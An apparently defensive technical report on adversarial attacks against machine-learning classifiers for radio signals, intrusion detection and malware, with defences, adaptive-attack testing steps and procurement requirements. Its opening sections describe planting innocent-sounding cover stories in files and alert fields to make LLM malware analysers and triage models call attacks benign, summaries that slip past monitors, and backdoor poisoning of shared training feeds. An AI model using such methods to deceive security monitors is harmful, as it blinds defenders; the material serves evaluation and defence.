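The protection with the best average result did worse than simple marking against attacks that used false authority, so a buyer should ask for results broken down by attack and task. The misleading summaries left the attack out or played it down and rarely contained the word "benign", so a monitor that looked only for false labels would have missed them.

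Choi and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models. They added text that offered an innocent explanation for the program's suspicious functions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had called 35 of the 50 Windows files malicious, and the added text changed 30 of those verdicts to benign. Explicit orders changed none. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 altered files benign, but rated 25 and 15 of them, respectively, as less than malicious. These two counts may overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models may have rated some of them less than malicious even before they were altered.

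In a repeat of the test, warning Gemini that text inside a file is an unverified claim reduced the benign verdicts from 29 to 15. The cover story also had to suit the malware. On 40 malicious Linux files, many of which resembled software for hijacking small devices, the story produced a benign verdict only 16 times. A test with one standard story will therefore underestimate an attacker who writes a story to match the file.

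A separate paper with the same short name, *ALIBI* (2026), studies attacks that use programmers' comments to mislead models that search code for security flaws. An attacker can rewrite comments freely because they have no effect on what the program does. Testers can measure the comments' influence directly by giving the model the same code with and without them.

#### A filter that loses attacks

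Canale's November 2026 experiments measured the effect on a whole security team, using a simulated network with 26 types of attack. A language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks, even when nobody tried to deceive it. Cover stories placed in fields the attacker could write to made it dismiss more attacks, while fixed instructions rarely did.

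A model that discards a third of the attacks can still help, depending on how many alarms people can read. In the earlier example, a team faced 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, examined 1,000 at random and found about ten of the true ones. If Canale's rates applied there, the model would leave about 1,000 false alarms and 55 to 68 true ones. The team could read nearly all of these and would find 53 to 64 of the true ones. A team that already reads every alarm would only lose attacks by adding the model. An opponent who can write a good cover story can also influence which attacks the model discards.

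Canale also tested a fixed rule that sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when it reports high confidence. In three simulated networks, this system using Gemini 4 found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and none of seven that an adaptive attacker tried to hide. Because these samples are small, the true rates of wrong closure could be as high as 11% and 35% at 95% confidence. On three new networks, the model wrongly closed four attacks.

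Further training can make such a model worse. After Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36%. The test set therefore needs attack types that the developers have never used for training or tuning.

### Poisoning the shared feeds

Security products need constant retraining because malware changes, and much of the new training data comes from shared feeds. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. They also describe a case on VirusTotal, a widely used file-sharing and scanning service, in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which led to that family being misclassified.

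An attacker who wants to ruin a model's overall accuracy with wrong labels may have to poison a large share of the training set, and the vendor will probably notice the drop. A backdoor needs far less poisoned data, and *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) showed that 1% of the training set can be enough. In a public collection with 600,000 training files, that is 6,000 benign programs carrying the pattern that the attacker later puts into malware. Every poisoned file is correctly labelled, so checking for labelling errors won't find them, and accuracy on ordinary files barely changes. Vassilev and colleagues add that some standard methods of cleaning training data failed against this attack.

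An outsider may be unable to supply one percent of a private collection, but a feed that accepts files from anybody makes this much easier. Feeds also spread mistakes, because many vendors learn from the same files and from each other's verdicts. If five scanners each mislabel 5% of files and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about once in 900 files. If four of them copy the first, the majority is wrong once in 20, although the record still shows five scanners in agreement.

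A buyer can ask what share of the training files came from open submissions, how much any one source contributed, and how many labels are based on independent analysis. The vendor can also measure the risk of poisoning by retraining a copy of its model with a harmless marker in 0.1%, 1% and 2% of the benign files, then checking how much marked malware gets through. If the detector fails at 0.1% and a single anonymous source can supply that much, the submission feed is a bigger weakness than any that an evasion test is likely to find.

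## Hardening a classifier and checking that the defence holds

A buyer whose classifier fails these tests can choose among several defences, which differ mainly in how much assurance they give. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee, but only against small perturbations. Adversarial training has no such guarantee, but it usually still helps somewhat when the attacker knows about it. Filters that reject or clean suspect inputs give the least assurance, because an attacker who knows the filter can design an input to get past it. These methods all defend against evasion and don't protect against poisoned training data.

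### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise added, and reports the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the input, and let p be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get that label.

An attacker who changes the input by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so most copies keep their label. However oddly the underlying classifier behaves, the winning share can't fall below

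Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂ / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. The label keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true whenever ‖r‖₂ is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified radius is the size of perturbation below which a smoothed classifier's output is guaranteed not to change. Kim and colleagues, who applied smoothing to a modulation classifier, take this guarantee from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. It covers any perturbation within the radius, however the attacker found it, including by methods that nobody has invented yet. The software estimates the probability of the most likely class from a limited number of noisy copies of the signal, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

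#### What the guarantee costs on 256 numbers

Suppose a signal of 256 numbers is scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and the added noise has σ = 0.1. If at least 90% of the noisy copies get the same label, R is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128. A perturbation of that length has an energy of about 0.016, so the guarantee covers perturbations up to a PSR of about −18 dB.

The noise has an energy of 256 × 0.1² = 2.56, more than two and a half times the signal's, so even a perfectly clean signal would reach the classifier at an SNR of about −4 dB. The 90% figure is an assumption and may well be unachievable at that SNR. In the earlier experiment on hiding a transmission from an eavesdropper, noise alone caused errors below about −5 dB.

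Adding less noise makes the classifier's job easier but shrinks the radius in proportion.

| Added noise (σ) | SNR from that noise alone | Certified PSR if p = 0.9 | Certified PSR if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 dB | −18 dB | −13 dB |
| 0.0625 | 0 dB | −22 dB | −17 dB |
| 0.02 | 10 dB | −32 dB | −27 dB |

Only the least plausible entry, 99% agreement at an SNR of −4 dB, reaches the −13 dB allowed to the radio opponent in the earlier threat description.

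The same factor of √n that gives the attacker an advantage over noise causes the problem here. Noise spreads over all 256 entries, so its total length is about 16σ, but at p = 0.9 it protects only against perturbations of length up to 1.28σ.

The vote also takes computing power. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.9 requires at least 29 copies, all with the same label. Showing that it is at least 0.99 requires at least 299. A receiver taking a million samples a second fills about 7,800 windows of 128 samples each second, so using 299 copies per window would mean running the network about 2.3 million times a second.

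#### Smoothing on a modulation classifier

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB. They first trained the network on ten noisy copies of each example. With σ at 0.001 or 0.005, accuracy under attack improved at every perturbation strength tested. They attribute this partly to the extra training data, since the network has more parameters than the training set has examples. Noise with a larger σ improved accuracy against strong perturbations but reduced it against weak ones.

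The researchers then had the classifier label 20 noisy copies of each signal (σ = 0.001) and took a vote. In one case, an attacker had perturbed a 64-QAM signal to look like 16-QAM. The classifier labelled 14 copies as 64-QAM and six as 16-QAM. Twenty fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 11.5% of the time, which is above the researchers' 5% limit, so the classifier abstained. In another case, it correctly labelled all 20 copies of a perturbed 64-QAM signal.

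The vote shows which label would probably win among a larger number of copies, but Kim and colleagues didn't calculate a certified radius. A rough estimate can start from a figure given by Zhang and colleagues at the University of Arizona, who used the same dataset: changing every value by 0.002 makes a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal. Noise with σ = 0.001 has a quarter of that power, so it is about 16 dB weaker. Twenty unanimous votes establish a p of 0.86, which gives an R of about 0.0011 and a certified PSR of about −39 dB. At an SNR of 10 dB, such a perturbation has about one eight-hundredth of the noise's power. The noise training clearly helped, but the published attacks that did real damage were far stronger than this, so the guarantee adds almost nothing at this setting.

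The Arizona team doubts that certified defences are practical for radio because a meaningful limit on the attacker's perturbation is hard to set. A written threat description can supply that limit, since the opponent's own link has to keep working. The calculation above suggests a different obstacle, that the classifier may not tolerate enough noise to reach the limit.

The guarantee also ensures only that a small perturbation won't change the label. If the smoothed classifier mislabels the clean signal, it will give the perturbed one the same wrong label, and that label will still be certified. The guarantee doesn't cover forged transmissions built from scratch, like those in the fingerprinting tests, because they aren't small changes to an existing signal.

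Smoothing suits connection records even less. Suppose an operator adds noise of half a standard deviation to each feature and reaches p = 0.99. R is then about 1.2 standard deviations. In the earlier invented login attempt, that covers an attacker who waits an extra 20 seconds but not one who waits an extra 40. The noise also changes the recorded duration of a four-second connection by ten seconds or so, which may hide the differences the detector relies on.

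### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each one:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of J(θ, x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training attacks each batch of training signals using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed signals. The attacks therefore always target the network's current weaknesses. Nobody can exactly find the perturbations that maximise the loss, so training software usually approximates them with a few steps of projected gradient descent. Seven steps add seven gradient calculations to every update, so each update takes about eight times as much computing as in ordinary training.

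*SafeAMC*, by Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, applies this to two networks on the RML2018.01A dataset. The test signals have SNRs from −20 to 30 dB, which lowers all the accuracies.

| Network | Perturbations in training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of VT-CNN2 | None | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Version of VT-CNN2 | −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
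| ResNet (deeper) | None | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet (deeper) | −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet (deeper) | −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Adversarial training made both networks much harder to fool, but it cut the ResNet's accuracy on ordinary signals by almost 25 points, to slightly below that of the smaller hardened network. Training against stronger perturbations made the ResNet worse in every column, including the one for the strongest attack. Maroto and colleagues recommend tuning the strength of the perturbations used in training.

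Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how often an opponent attacks. At a PSR of −20 dB, the hardened ResNet gains 14.8 points on attacked signals and loses 24.7 on the rest, so it gives more correct answers overall only if opponents perturb more than about 63% of signals. For the smaller network, the threshold is 29%. An operator who considers an error caused by an opponent ten times as serious as an ordinary one would accept the hardened ResNet once opponents perturb about 14% of signals.

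Even these figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the defence, because they are for a perturbation that reaches the receiver intact. When Maroto and colleagues added noise 20 dB weaker than the signal during transmission, the undefended ResNet's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 25.1% while the hardened one's barely changed, so the gain from training shrank to less than eight percentage points.

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable. Maroto and colleagues found that a perturbation at −20 dB can make a 16-QAM signal really look like 64-QAM, or the reverse, so even the best possible classifier could only guess between them.

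Their most encouraging result is that hardening appears to change what the network learns. They generated perturbations to make a signal look more like BPSK. Against the ordinary network, the perturbation moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. Against the hardened network, it moved them towards the two positions that BPSK uses, much as it would against the statistically optimal method. If this holds for other modulations, an opponent who disguises its own transmission has to distort the symbols that its intended receiver needs, which causes bit errors.

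#### Training against the wrong attack

The Arizona team found that the perturbations used in training have to be close in strength to the attacker's. A version of VT-CNN2 trained on strong one-step perturbations resisted similar ones, but it could do worse against much weaker ones than a network without such training.

In the team's defence, a first network estimates whether a signal is unperturbed or perturbed at one of three strengths, then passes it to a classifier trained for that level. The estimator is right 72% of the time and within one level about 97% of the time. At high SNR, the system kept about 60% accuracy under one-step attacks, including the strongest, which had reduced the original network to 10%. The team reports this improvement of up to 50 points for an attacker with perfect knowledge. The system was somewhat less accurate than the original network on unperturbed signals,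 mostly at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

The gain was only 8 points when the attacker switched to DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. After the team retrained the system on DeepFool examples, accuracy under that attack rose to 57%. The attacker's "perfect knowledge" is limited to the original network, which the attacker steals before the defender uses it to build the hardened system. The team describes no attack on the estimator or the retrained classifiers.

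Later work tries to reduce this dependence on known attacks. Owfi and colleagues use meta-learning, treating each attack method as a separate task. They look for starting weights that do well on a new task after a few updates. Once the classifier is in service, a small number of labelled pilot signals help it adjust to the local channel. Owfi and colleagues report significantly better accuracy when both the attack and the environment are unfamiliar. But the defender needs those labelled signals, and a receiver monitoring an uncooperative opponent may never get any.

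*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reviews earlier work and finds that the benefit of adversarial training for intrusion detectors also depends on the attack, the model and the training data. In the password-guessing experiment described earlier, retraining improved detection only for the variants that the researchers had added to the training data. An operator should therefore generate training examples by running altered attacks on a test network. Training on impossible connection records would lower accuracy in order to defend against attacks that no intruder can send.

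#### Fitting a hardened network into a small device

Adversarial training works less well on small networks, which is a problem for battery-powered sensors. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* compares two adversarially trained transformers. Under a projected gradient descent attack at a PNR of −10 dB, the large one was 63.1% accurate and the compact one 50.8%.

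Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Here the student is trained on perturbed signals to reproduce both the correct label and the teacher's attention map, which records how much weight a transformer gives each stretch of signal when it processes another. The student had 230,699 parameters to the teacher's 801,675, and both kept about 63% accuracy under the same attack. The defender still has to train the large network first, but the device in the field only has to run the small one.

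In a later comparison by much the same group, the student model took 0.09 seconds to classify 1,000 signals, compared with 0.21 seconds for the full-sized transformer. The student's total memory use was only slightly lower, at 1,571 megabytes compared with 1,678, even though its parameters should take up about one megabyte instead of three. The surrounding software evidently uses most of that memory, so a buyer should measure memory use on the actual device.

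### Rejecting suspect inputs

A system can refuse to label inputs that look wrong instead of trying to label every input correctly. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) feed the internal features that VT-CNN2 computes just before its decision to a support vector machine, which scores each modulation by how close the features are to those of known examples. The system rejects the signal if no score reaches a threshold.

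The researchers assumed the attacker knew about the defence, and attacked the system with universal perturbations designed to produce a wrong label with a score above the threshold. At a PNR of 0 dB and an SNR of 10 dB, the defended system's accuracy was almost 20 points higher than the undefended network's.

However, the threshold also rejects 10% of the clean signals that the system would have labelled correctly. If a receiver handles 10,000 signals a day and an opponent has perturbed ten of them, nearly all of the thousand or so rejections will be false alarms. Rejection is therefore useful only if the system then handles the rejected signals sensibly, such as by passing them to a slower second method, and if an opponent can't benefit from the rejection itself.

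A later design builds the detector into the classifier. A vision transformer cuts its input into patches and adds an extra element, called a token, that gathers information from all of them for the final label. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, add a second token whose only job is to report whether somebody has perturbed the signal. Training combines the two tasks, with nine tenths of the weight on detection:

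loss = 0.1 × (loss on the modulation label) + 0.9 × (loss on "clean" or "perturbed")

Against projected gradient descent attacks, the token detected 80% of perturbed signals at a perturbation-to-noise ratio of −10 dB and 68% at 0 dB. It did not measurably slow the system, which took 0.21 seconds per 1,000 signals, the same as an ordinary transformer of this size. Neural rejection took 2.43 seconds.

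Alatawi's defence for intrusion detectors also puts perturbed inputs in a separate class. Several models trained together sort connections into normal, attack and adversarial, and a second stage identifies the type of attack. On a dataset with 20 kinds of attack, the defence reduced the average share of adversarial records that were classified as normal from 41% to 3%.

Those records came from attacks on a separate neural network, so the 3% measures protection against transferred attacks only. The figure may also be low simply because the ensemble learned to spot records that contradicted themselves, like the one with 1.05 SYN flags in the earlier example. In that case, it would catch researchers' attacks very reliably but miss an intruder who sends real traffic. A buyer can check for this by testing the ensemble on recaptured traffic from altered attacks.

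Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, describe a defence that distorts the feedback an attacker gets from probing the detector. Their software looks for signs of probing, then makes small changes to the traffic features the attacker seems to be exploiting. They report that this misleads the attacker without reducing the detector's accuracy. It can help only against an attacker who learns from the live system, not one who has bought a copy of the detector. A patient attacker may also be able to average out the changes. If they are random and independent, averaging 100 repeats of each measurement reduces their effect to a tenth.

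### Cleaning the signal

A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier sees the signal. The older kind is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the signal into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it, ideally without the perturbation. The Arizona team rebuilt one from an earlier study. It restored accuracy to about 50% against a weak perturbation at high SNR, but to only about 10% against stronger ones. The earlier study had tested only weak perturbations.

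The team got a similar result with a defence that averages six classifiers, three reading I/Q samples and three reading the signal's frequencies. It had done very well in an earlier study with four modulations. With 11 modulations, a frequency-based classifier was noticeably less accurate than its I/Q counterpart, and the accuracy of the six-classifier average stayed near 50% even against the weak perturbation. A buyer should test any published defence on the full set of signals the receiver has to recognise.

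Liu and colleagues used a newer kind of denoiser. During training, the software mixes a clean signal x with random noise e in proportions set by a number t between 0 and 1,

xₜ = t x + (1 − t) e

and the network learns to recover x from the mixture. In use, the network receives the suspect signal together with a fixed value of t, as if it were a mixture of that kind, and returns its estimate of the clean signal in a single pass. A low t tells it to expect a lot of noise, so it changes the signal more. At t = 0.9 the classifier labelled 80.4% of clean signals correctly, at 0.85 it labelled 70.0%, and at 0.7 only 37.7%.

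Liu and colleagues report that, with t fixed at 0.85, the denoiser's accuracy under projected gradient descent was at least 20.58% higher in relative terms than that of adversarial training. At the strongest setting, the denoiser kept 37.1% accuracy, against about 31% or less for adversarial training. Its advantage was much larger under two attacks that search for the smallest workable perturbation, where it kept 60% and 61% accuracy and the adversarially trained classifier kept 30% and 32%.

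Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on one graphics card, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training. For a classifier this small, the choice between them should not depend on training time.

### Why defences fail once the attacker knows about them

The Arizona team notes that stronger attacks have often got past newly proposed defences, and Maroto and colleagues warn that filters, autoencoders and ensembles may fail against an attacker who knows the full model. The defences that failed had usually left the weakness in place and only stopped the researchers' own test from finding it.

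Suppose the linear classifier from the start of this report now rounds each of its 256 inputs to the nearest 0.1 before adding them up. A tiny change to an input usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows the gradient never changes the input. A tester who relied on that attack would report perfect robustness. But if the attacker subtracts 0.05 from every input, about half of the rounded values fall by 0.1. The sum falls by about 12.8, as it did without the rounding.

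Random steps in a defence cause a similar problem because the gradient changes from run to run, but an attacker can average it over many runs. Detectors often fail for another reason. Researchers test them with perturbations designed only to fool the classifier and not to look normal, so catching these is weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who also tries to evade it.

### How to run an adaptive attack

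The tester looks for the best attack on the complete system, including the defence.

1. Define success for the whole system. If there is a detector, the perturbed signal has to get a wrong label and also escape rejection, within the budget in the threat description.
2. Compute the gradient through every part of the system. Where a part has no useful gradient, as with rounding, use a smooth substitute when calculating the direction and the real part when checking the result. Where a part is random, average over many runs.
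3. Aim at the classifier and the detector together. With J₁ as the classifier's loss on the true label and J₂ as the detector's loss on the answer "perturbed", maximise J₁ + λJ₂. Try several values of λ, because the best balance isn't known in advance.
4. Allow any perturbation up to the budget, not only the largest. A weaker one may be harder to detect.
5. Use many steps, several step sizes and different random starting points, and stop only when more effort no longer finds more errors.
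6. Add attacks that don't use the defended system's gradient, including query attacks and perturbations transferred from the undefended model.
7. Count a signal as safe only if it survived every attack.

A tester can tell from the results that a search has failed. As the permitted perturbation grows, accuracy should keep falling, eventually to zero, because an opponent with unlimited power could replace the signal with a different one. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the tester should suspect that the attack failed before crediting the defence. The accuracy of the two-step system from Arizona, for example, stayed at about 60% whether the perturbation was roughly 16 dB or only 2 dB weaker than the signal. This may be because the hardened classifiers had learned to recognise perturbations made for the original network.

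A white-box attack should do at least as much harm as a black-box one, since the white-box attacker can always ignore its knowledge of the model. The white-box search is broken if a transferred or query attack does more harm, if a one-step attack beats one with many steps, or if random noise does as well as either of those.

The distilled student passes this check. Its gradient was less than a quarter the size of the ordinary network's, which can be a sign of real robustness or of the rounding problem. But the direct attack cut its accuracy to about 63%, while attacks transferred from another model left it at 80%, so the gradient was evidently still useful to an attacker.

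#### Checking the indicator token

In the indicator-token study, Zhang and colleagues designed their attacks for the complete system, which is a stronger test than most studies use. The search followed the combined gradient of the classifier and the detector, and stopped only when the classifier mislabelled the signal and the token indicated that it was clean. All the attacks were white-box and used 1,000 test signals at an SNR of 10 dB.

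Two choices made the test easier for the defence than it should have been. The attack always gave the classifier and the detector equal weight, and in the tests that specified attack strength by PNR, every perturbation used its full permitted power. Under the one-step attack, the token detected 85% of signals at a PNR of −10 dB and 89% at 0 dB, so an attacker allowed 0 dB could make detection less likely by using less power.

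As printed, the study's multi-step algorithm calculates its gradient at the original signal in every round, which would reduce it to a one-step attack. This is probably a misprint, because the multi-step and one-step attacks gave quite different results, but a buyer who wants to repeat the test should check the code. The study also reports accuracy and the share of attacks missed, but no separate false alarm rate for clean signals, which an operator would need before switching the detector on.

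#### Checking the 2026 denoiser

Liu and colleagues tested seven attack methods at several strengths, a wider range than in most radio studies. But they describe no attack that computes its gradient through the denoiser, and from their results, the attacks appear to have targeted only the classifier.

At the lowest strength and t = 0.85, accuracy was 42.3% under projected gradient descent and 46.7% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two improved versions of projected gradient descent, so it should have lowered accuracy at least as much. At t = 0.7, the system correctly classified 37.7% of clean signals and 40.0% of signals perturbed by one of the simpler attacks. An attacker who knew about the denoiser would be unlikely to choose a perturbation that raised accuracy.

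If the attacks did target the bare classifier, that would also explain the largest gains. A method that searches for the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the signal just across the decision boundary. Almost any later alteration may push it back. An attacker who included the denoiser in the search would move the signal further past the boundary.

The missing test, an attack on the denoiser and classifier together, would be easy to run. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network that processes each signal once and adds no randomness, so software can compute the gradient through both. Until somebody runs that test, the denoiser's figures show protection only against an opponent who doesn't know it is there. They shouldn't count as evidence that it beats adversarial training against an informed opponent.

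### Choosing a defence

A buyer can combine defences, for example by adversarially training a classifier and letting it reject doubtful signals. The buyer then has to test the combination by attacking it as a whole, because two defences that each stop most attacks may both miss the same one.

| Defence | Guarantee | Cost in accuracy | Cost in computing | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Proof that the label can't change within R, at a stated confidence | Depends on the noise; probably severe at useful radii | Tens to hundreds of classifications per input | Strong radio signals where the opponent can deliver only a very weak perturbation; rarely connection records |
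| Adversarial training | None, but direct attacks on the hardened network confirm a benefit | 8 to 30 points on clean radio signals in *SafeAMC* | About eight times the training with a seven-step attack; nothing extra in use | Radio classifiers that opponents attack often; intrusion detectors, if the examples come from real altered traffic |
| Distillation of a hardened network | None | Limited by the teacher's accuracy | Two rounds of training; less than half the time per signal in use | Battery-powered radio sensors |
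| Neural rejection | None; tested with attacks that allow for the threshold | Rejects 10% of correctly labelled clean signals | About 12 times as long as a transformer | Receivers with a second method for rejected signals |
| Indicator token | None; tested with attacks on classifier and detector together | False alarm rate on clean signals not reported | No extra time in use | Transformer-based radio classifiers, after a test with weaker perturbations |
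| Denoising | None; no published attack through the denoiser | Clean accuracy of 70% at the chosen setting, 80% with lighter cleaning | About an hour of training; one extra network in use | Radio classifiers that the owner can't retrain, after an adaptive test |
| Separate class for adversarial traffic | None; tested on transferred attacks only | Depends on the site's benign traffic | Several models per connection | Intrusion detectors facing opponents without a copy, after a test on recaptured traffic |
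| Misleading a prober | None | Little, according to its designers | Continuous monitoring for probes | Intrusion detectors whose responses outsiders can observe |

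## Writing the requirements and running the classifier in service

Most of these defences have no guarantee, so some attacks will still succeed. The buyer has to state in writing how well the classifier must perform under attack, then plan for the errors that still occur.

A testable requirement specifies the attacker, the conditions, the pass mark and the number of tests, and the buyer and supplier agree on these before testing begins. A requirement such as "The classifier shall resist adversarial attack" is useless because the supplier can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. The two drafts below are for the imaginary monitoring receiver and intrusion detector in the earlier threat table, and their figures are illustrative.

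### A requirement for the modulation classifier

> At a received SNR of 10 dB, the receiver shall give the correct final label to at least 80% of transmissions in each listed modulation. The attacker is the sender, who knows the weights, the training data and the defences. The sender may add any perturbation up to the PSR listed for that modulation, provided its own link still works. An abstention counts as correct only if the transmission reaches an analyst. The receiver passes if, for each modulation, at least 252 of 300 test transmissions each count as correct under every attack in the test plan. With no attack, it shall label at least 95% of transmissions correctly and abstain on no more than 2%. If it fails, it may rank transmissions for the analyst but may not discard any.

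| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| SNR of 10 dB | An average over many SNRs mixes easy signals with hopeless ones. The buyer adds a line for each other SNR that matters. |
| Final label | The analyst acts on one label per transmission, and accuracy on single windows can be much better or worse. |
| Each listed modulation | The opponent will choose whichever modulation the classifier handles worst. |
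| Listed PSR, working link | The earlier link calculation allows about −7 dB for a robust modulation, −13 dB for a middling one and −22 dB for a dense one. |
| Attacker's knowledge | The opponent may capture a receiver. |
| Abstentions | The costly error is a watch-listed transmission that nobody sees. |
| Every attack | The opponent needs only one attack that works. |
| No attack | Hardening can reduce ordinary accuracy, and a receiver that abstains on everything would otherwise pass. |
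| If it fails | Without a stated consequence, a programme that is short of time will probably waive the requirement. |

The pass mark is 252 out of 300, rather than 240 (80%), to allow for luck. A classifier with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would reach 252 less than 5% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 87% would pass about 95% of the time. With only 30 tests, the pass mark would have to be 28, and the classifier would need a true accuracy of about 97% to pass as reliably. A supplier who objects to the cost of 300 tests may therefore still benefit from them.

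Published results suggest that few classifiers would pass. An adversarially trained classifier tested by Liu and colleagues fell to about 30% accuracy at this SNR, although their tests used single examples and more modulations. It is better to keep the pass mark and use the last clause to restrict what the classifier may do. Lowering the mark to 30% would let a product through, but the opponent could still hide 70% of its transmissions.

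### A requirement for the intrusion detector

> The detector shall use one alarm threshold, set so that no more than 0.01% of the site's benign connections raise an alarm. At that threshold, it shall catch at least 90% of runs of each listed attack within an hour, whether or not the attacker has altered the attack. The tester may change anything an intruder controls from one compromised computer, and may first make 1,800 trial connections and see which the network blocks. A run counts only if the attack achieves its purpose and the detector reads traffic captured at its normal position. The detector passes if it catches at least 45 of 46 runs of each attack. Up to 300,000 harmless connections a day, of any kind the tester can devise, shall add no more than 1,000 alarms.

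On the network in the earlier example, with 10 million connections a day, a false alarm rate of 0.01% means about 1,000 false alarms a day, the most the team can examine. The words "one alarm threshold" prevent a supplier from measuring detection at a sensitive setting and false alarms at a strict one. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of benign traffic. Even if 30,000 benign connections raise no alarm, the tester can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.01%. One day's traffic is enough to rule out a lucky result, but several weeks are better because backups, software updates and month-end work produce unusual connections.

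The requirement counts runs rather than connections because one run of a password-guessing program can produce hundreds of nearly identical connections, and one alarm may be enough to expose it. The one-hour limit excludes alarms that arrive after the intruder has finished. The 1,800 trials come from the threat table's rate of 20 a day over 90 days, though a tester can run them much faster. The tester should report altered and unaltered runs separately, since a detector may miss even an unaltered attack if the network is unfamiliar.

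Catching 45 of 46 runs, or 29 of 29, shows with 95% confidence that the detector's true detection rate is at least 90%. The two sides have to choose the number of runs before testing starts, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the detector passes will eventually pass a bad detector.

The last sentence of the requirement deals with decoys. A supplier could meet it by grouping repeated alarms from one source into a single alarm, so the tester should also check whether an intruder can hide a real attack inside such a group.

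Both requirements apply to one version of the system in one role. If the supplier retrains the model or changes its features, or if the operator moves the threshold or connects the detector to automatic blocking, the old result no longer counts and somebody has to repeat the tests.

### What a purchaser can copy from SABER

In the SABER exercises, DARPA will vary the red team's access across four levels, from white-box to hidden-box. The purchaser of a radio classifier could set the levels like this:

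| Level | What the red team gets |
|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data, defences and a working receiver |
| Grey-box | The architecture and the type of training data, but no weights |
| Black-box | Labels for a limited number of its own transmissions |
| Hidden-box | Public information and its own recordings, with no labels |

The gap in accuracy between levels of attacker knowledge shows how much the system depends on secrecy. If the receiver labels 85% of transmissions correctly against the hidden-box team but only 35% against the white-box team, the capture of a single receiver could reduce accuracy by 50 percentage points. The operator then knows to replace the model quickly after a capture. The formal requirement should still use the level in the threat description.

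Each SABER experiment lasts at least seven days. The red team learns from the results but doesn't exchange information with the system's developers during the test. It has to consider several sensors at once, and its score depends partly on the decisions of a human supervisor. DARPA will also test poisoned data pipelines, without guaranteeing that the developers will retrain on the poisoned data. A purchaser should also withhold that guarantee, since a real opponent can't be sure that its poisoned data will be used for retraining.

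The first experiment in each exercise sets a baseline, and Bastian aims to raise the red team's score R by 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three. Repeating the test is sensible because attackers improve with practice, but R can rise without more damage. Suppose remaining performance, time and cost all start at 0.5 with equal weights, so R is 2. If the red team halves its time and cost but does no more damage, R rises to 3. A purchaser should therefore record the three quantities separately.

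Bastian's briefing also says that when the US military tests cybersecurity, testers first look for weaknesses with the developers' cooperation and later attack as an opponent would. It says that the military has no equivalent for AI, and no test ground for AI red teams. A purchaser can test a classifier in the same order. Cooperative testing finds faults faster because testers don't have to guess how the system works, and the later attack also shows whether the operators notice it.

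### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend combining different kinds of sensors, because each attack they studied worked on only one kind. A printed pattern that hides a vehicle from a camera doesn't hide it from radar or from a receiver that picks up its radio signals. But they warn that a simple majority vote among them may fail, citing a road accident as an example.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Zhang and colleagues infer from the official accident investigation that the software relied on individual sensors as their detections appeared, instead of combining them. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, it changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each change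 erased the record of her earlier positions, and the software treated anything it labelled "other" as stationary. By the time it identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict her path.

Two of the three sensor systems had failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The investigators said this change would have prevented the collision.

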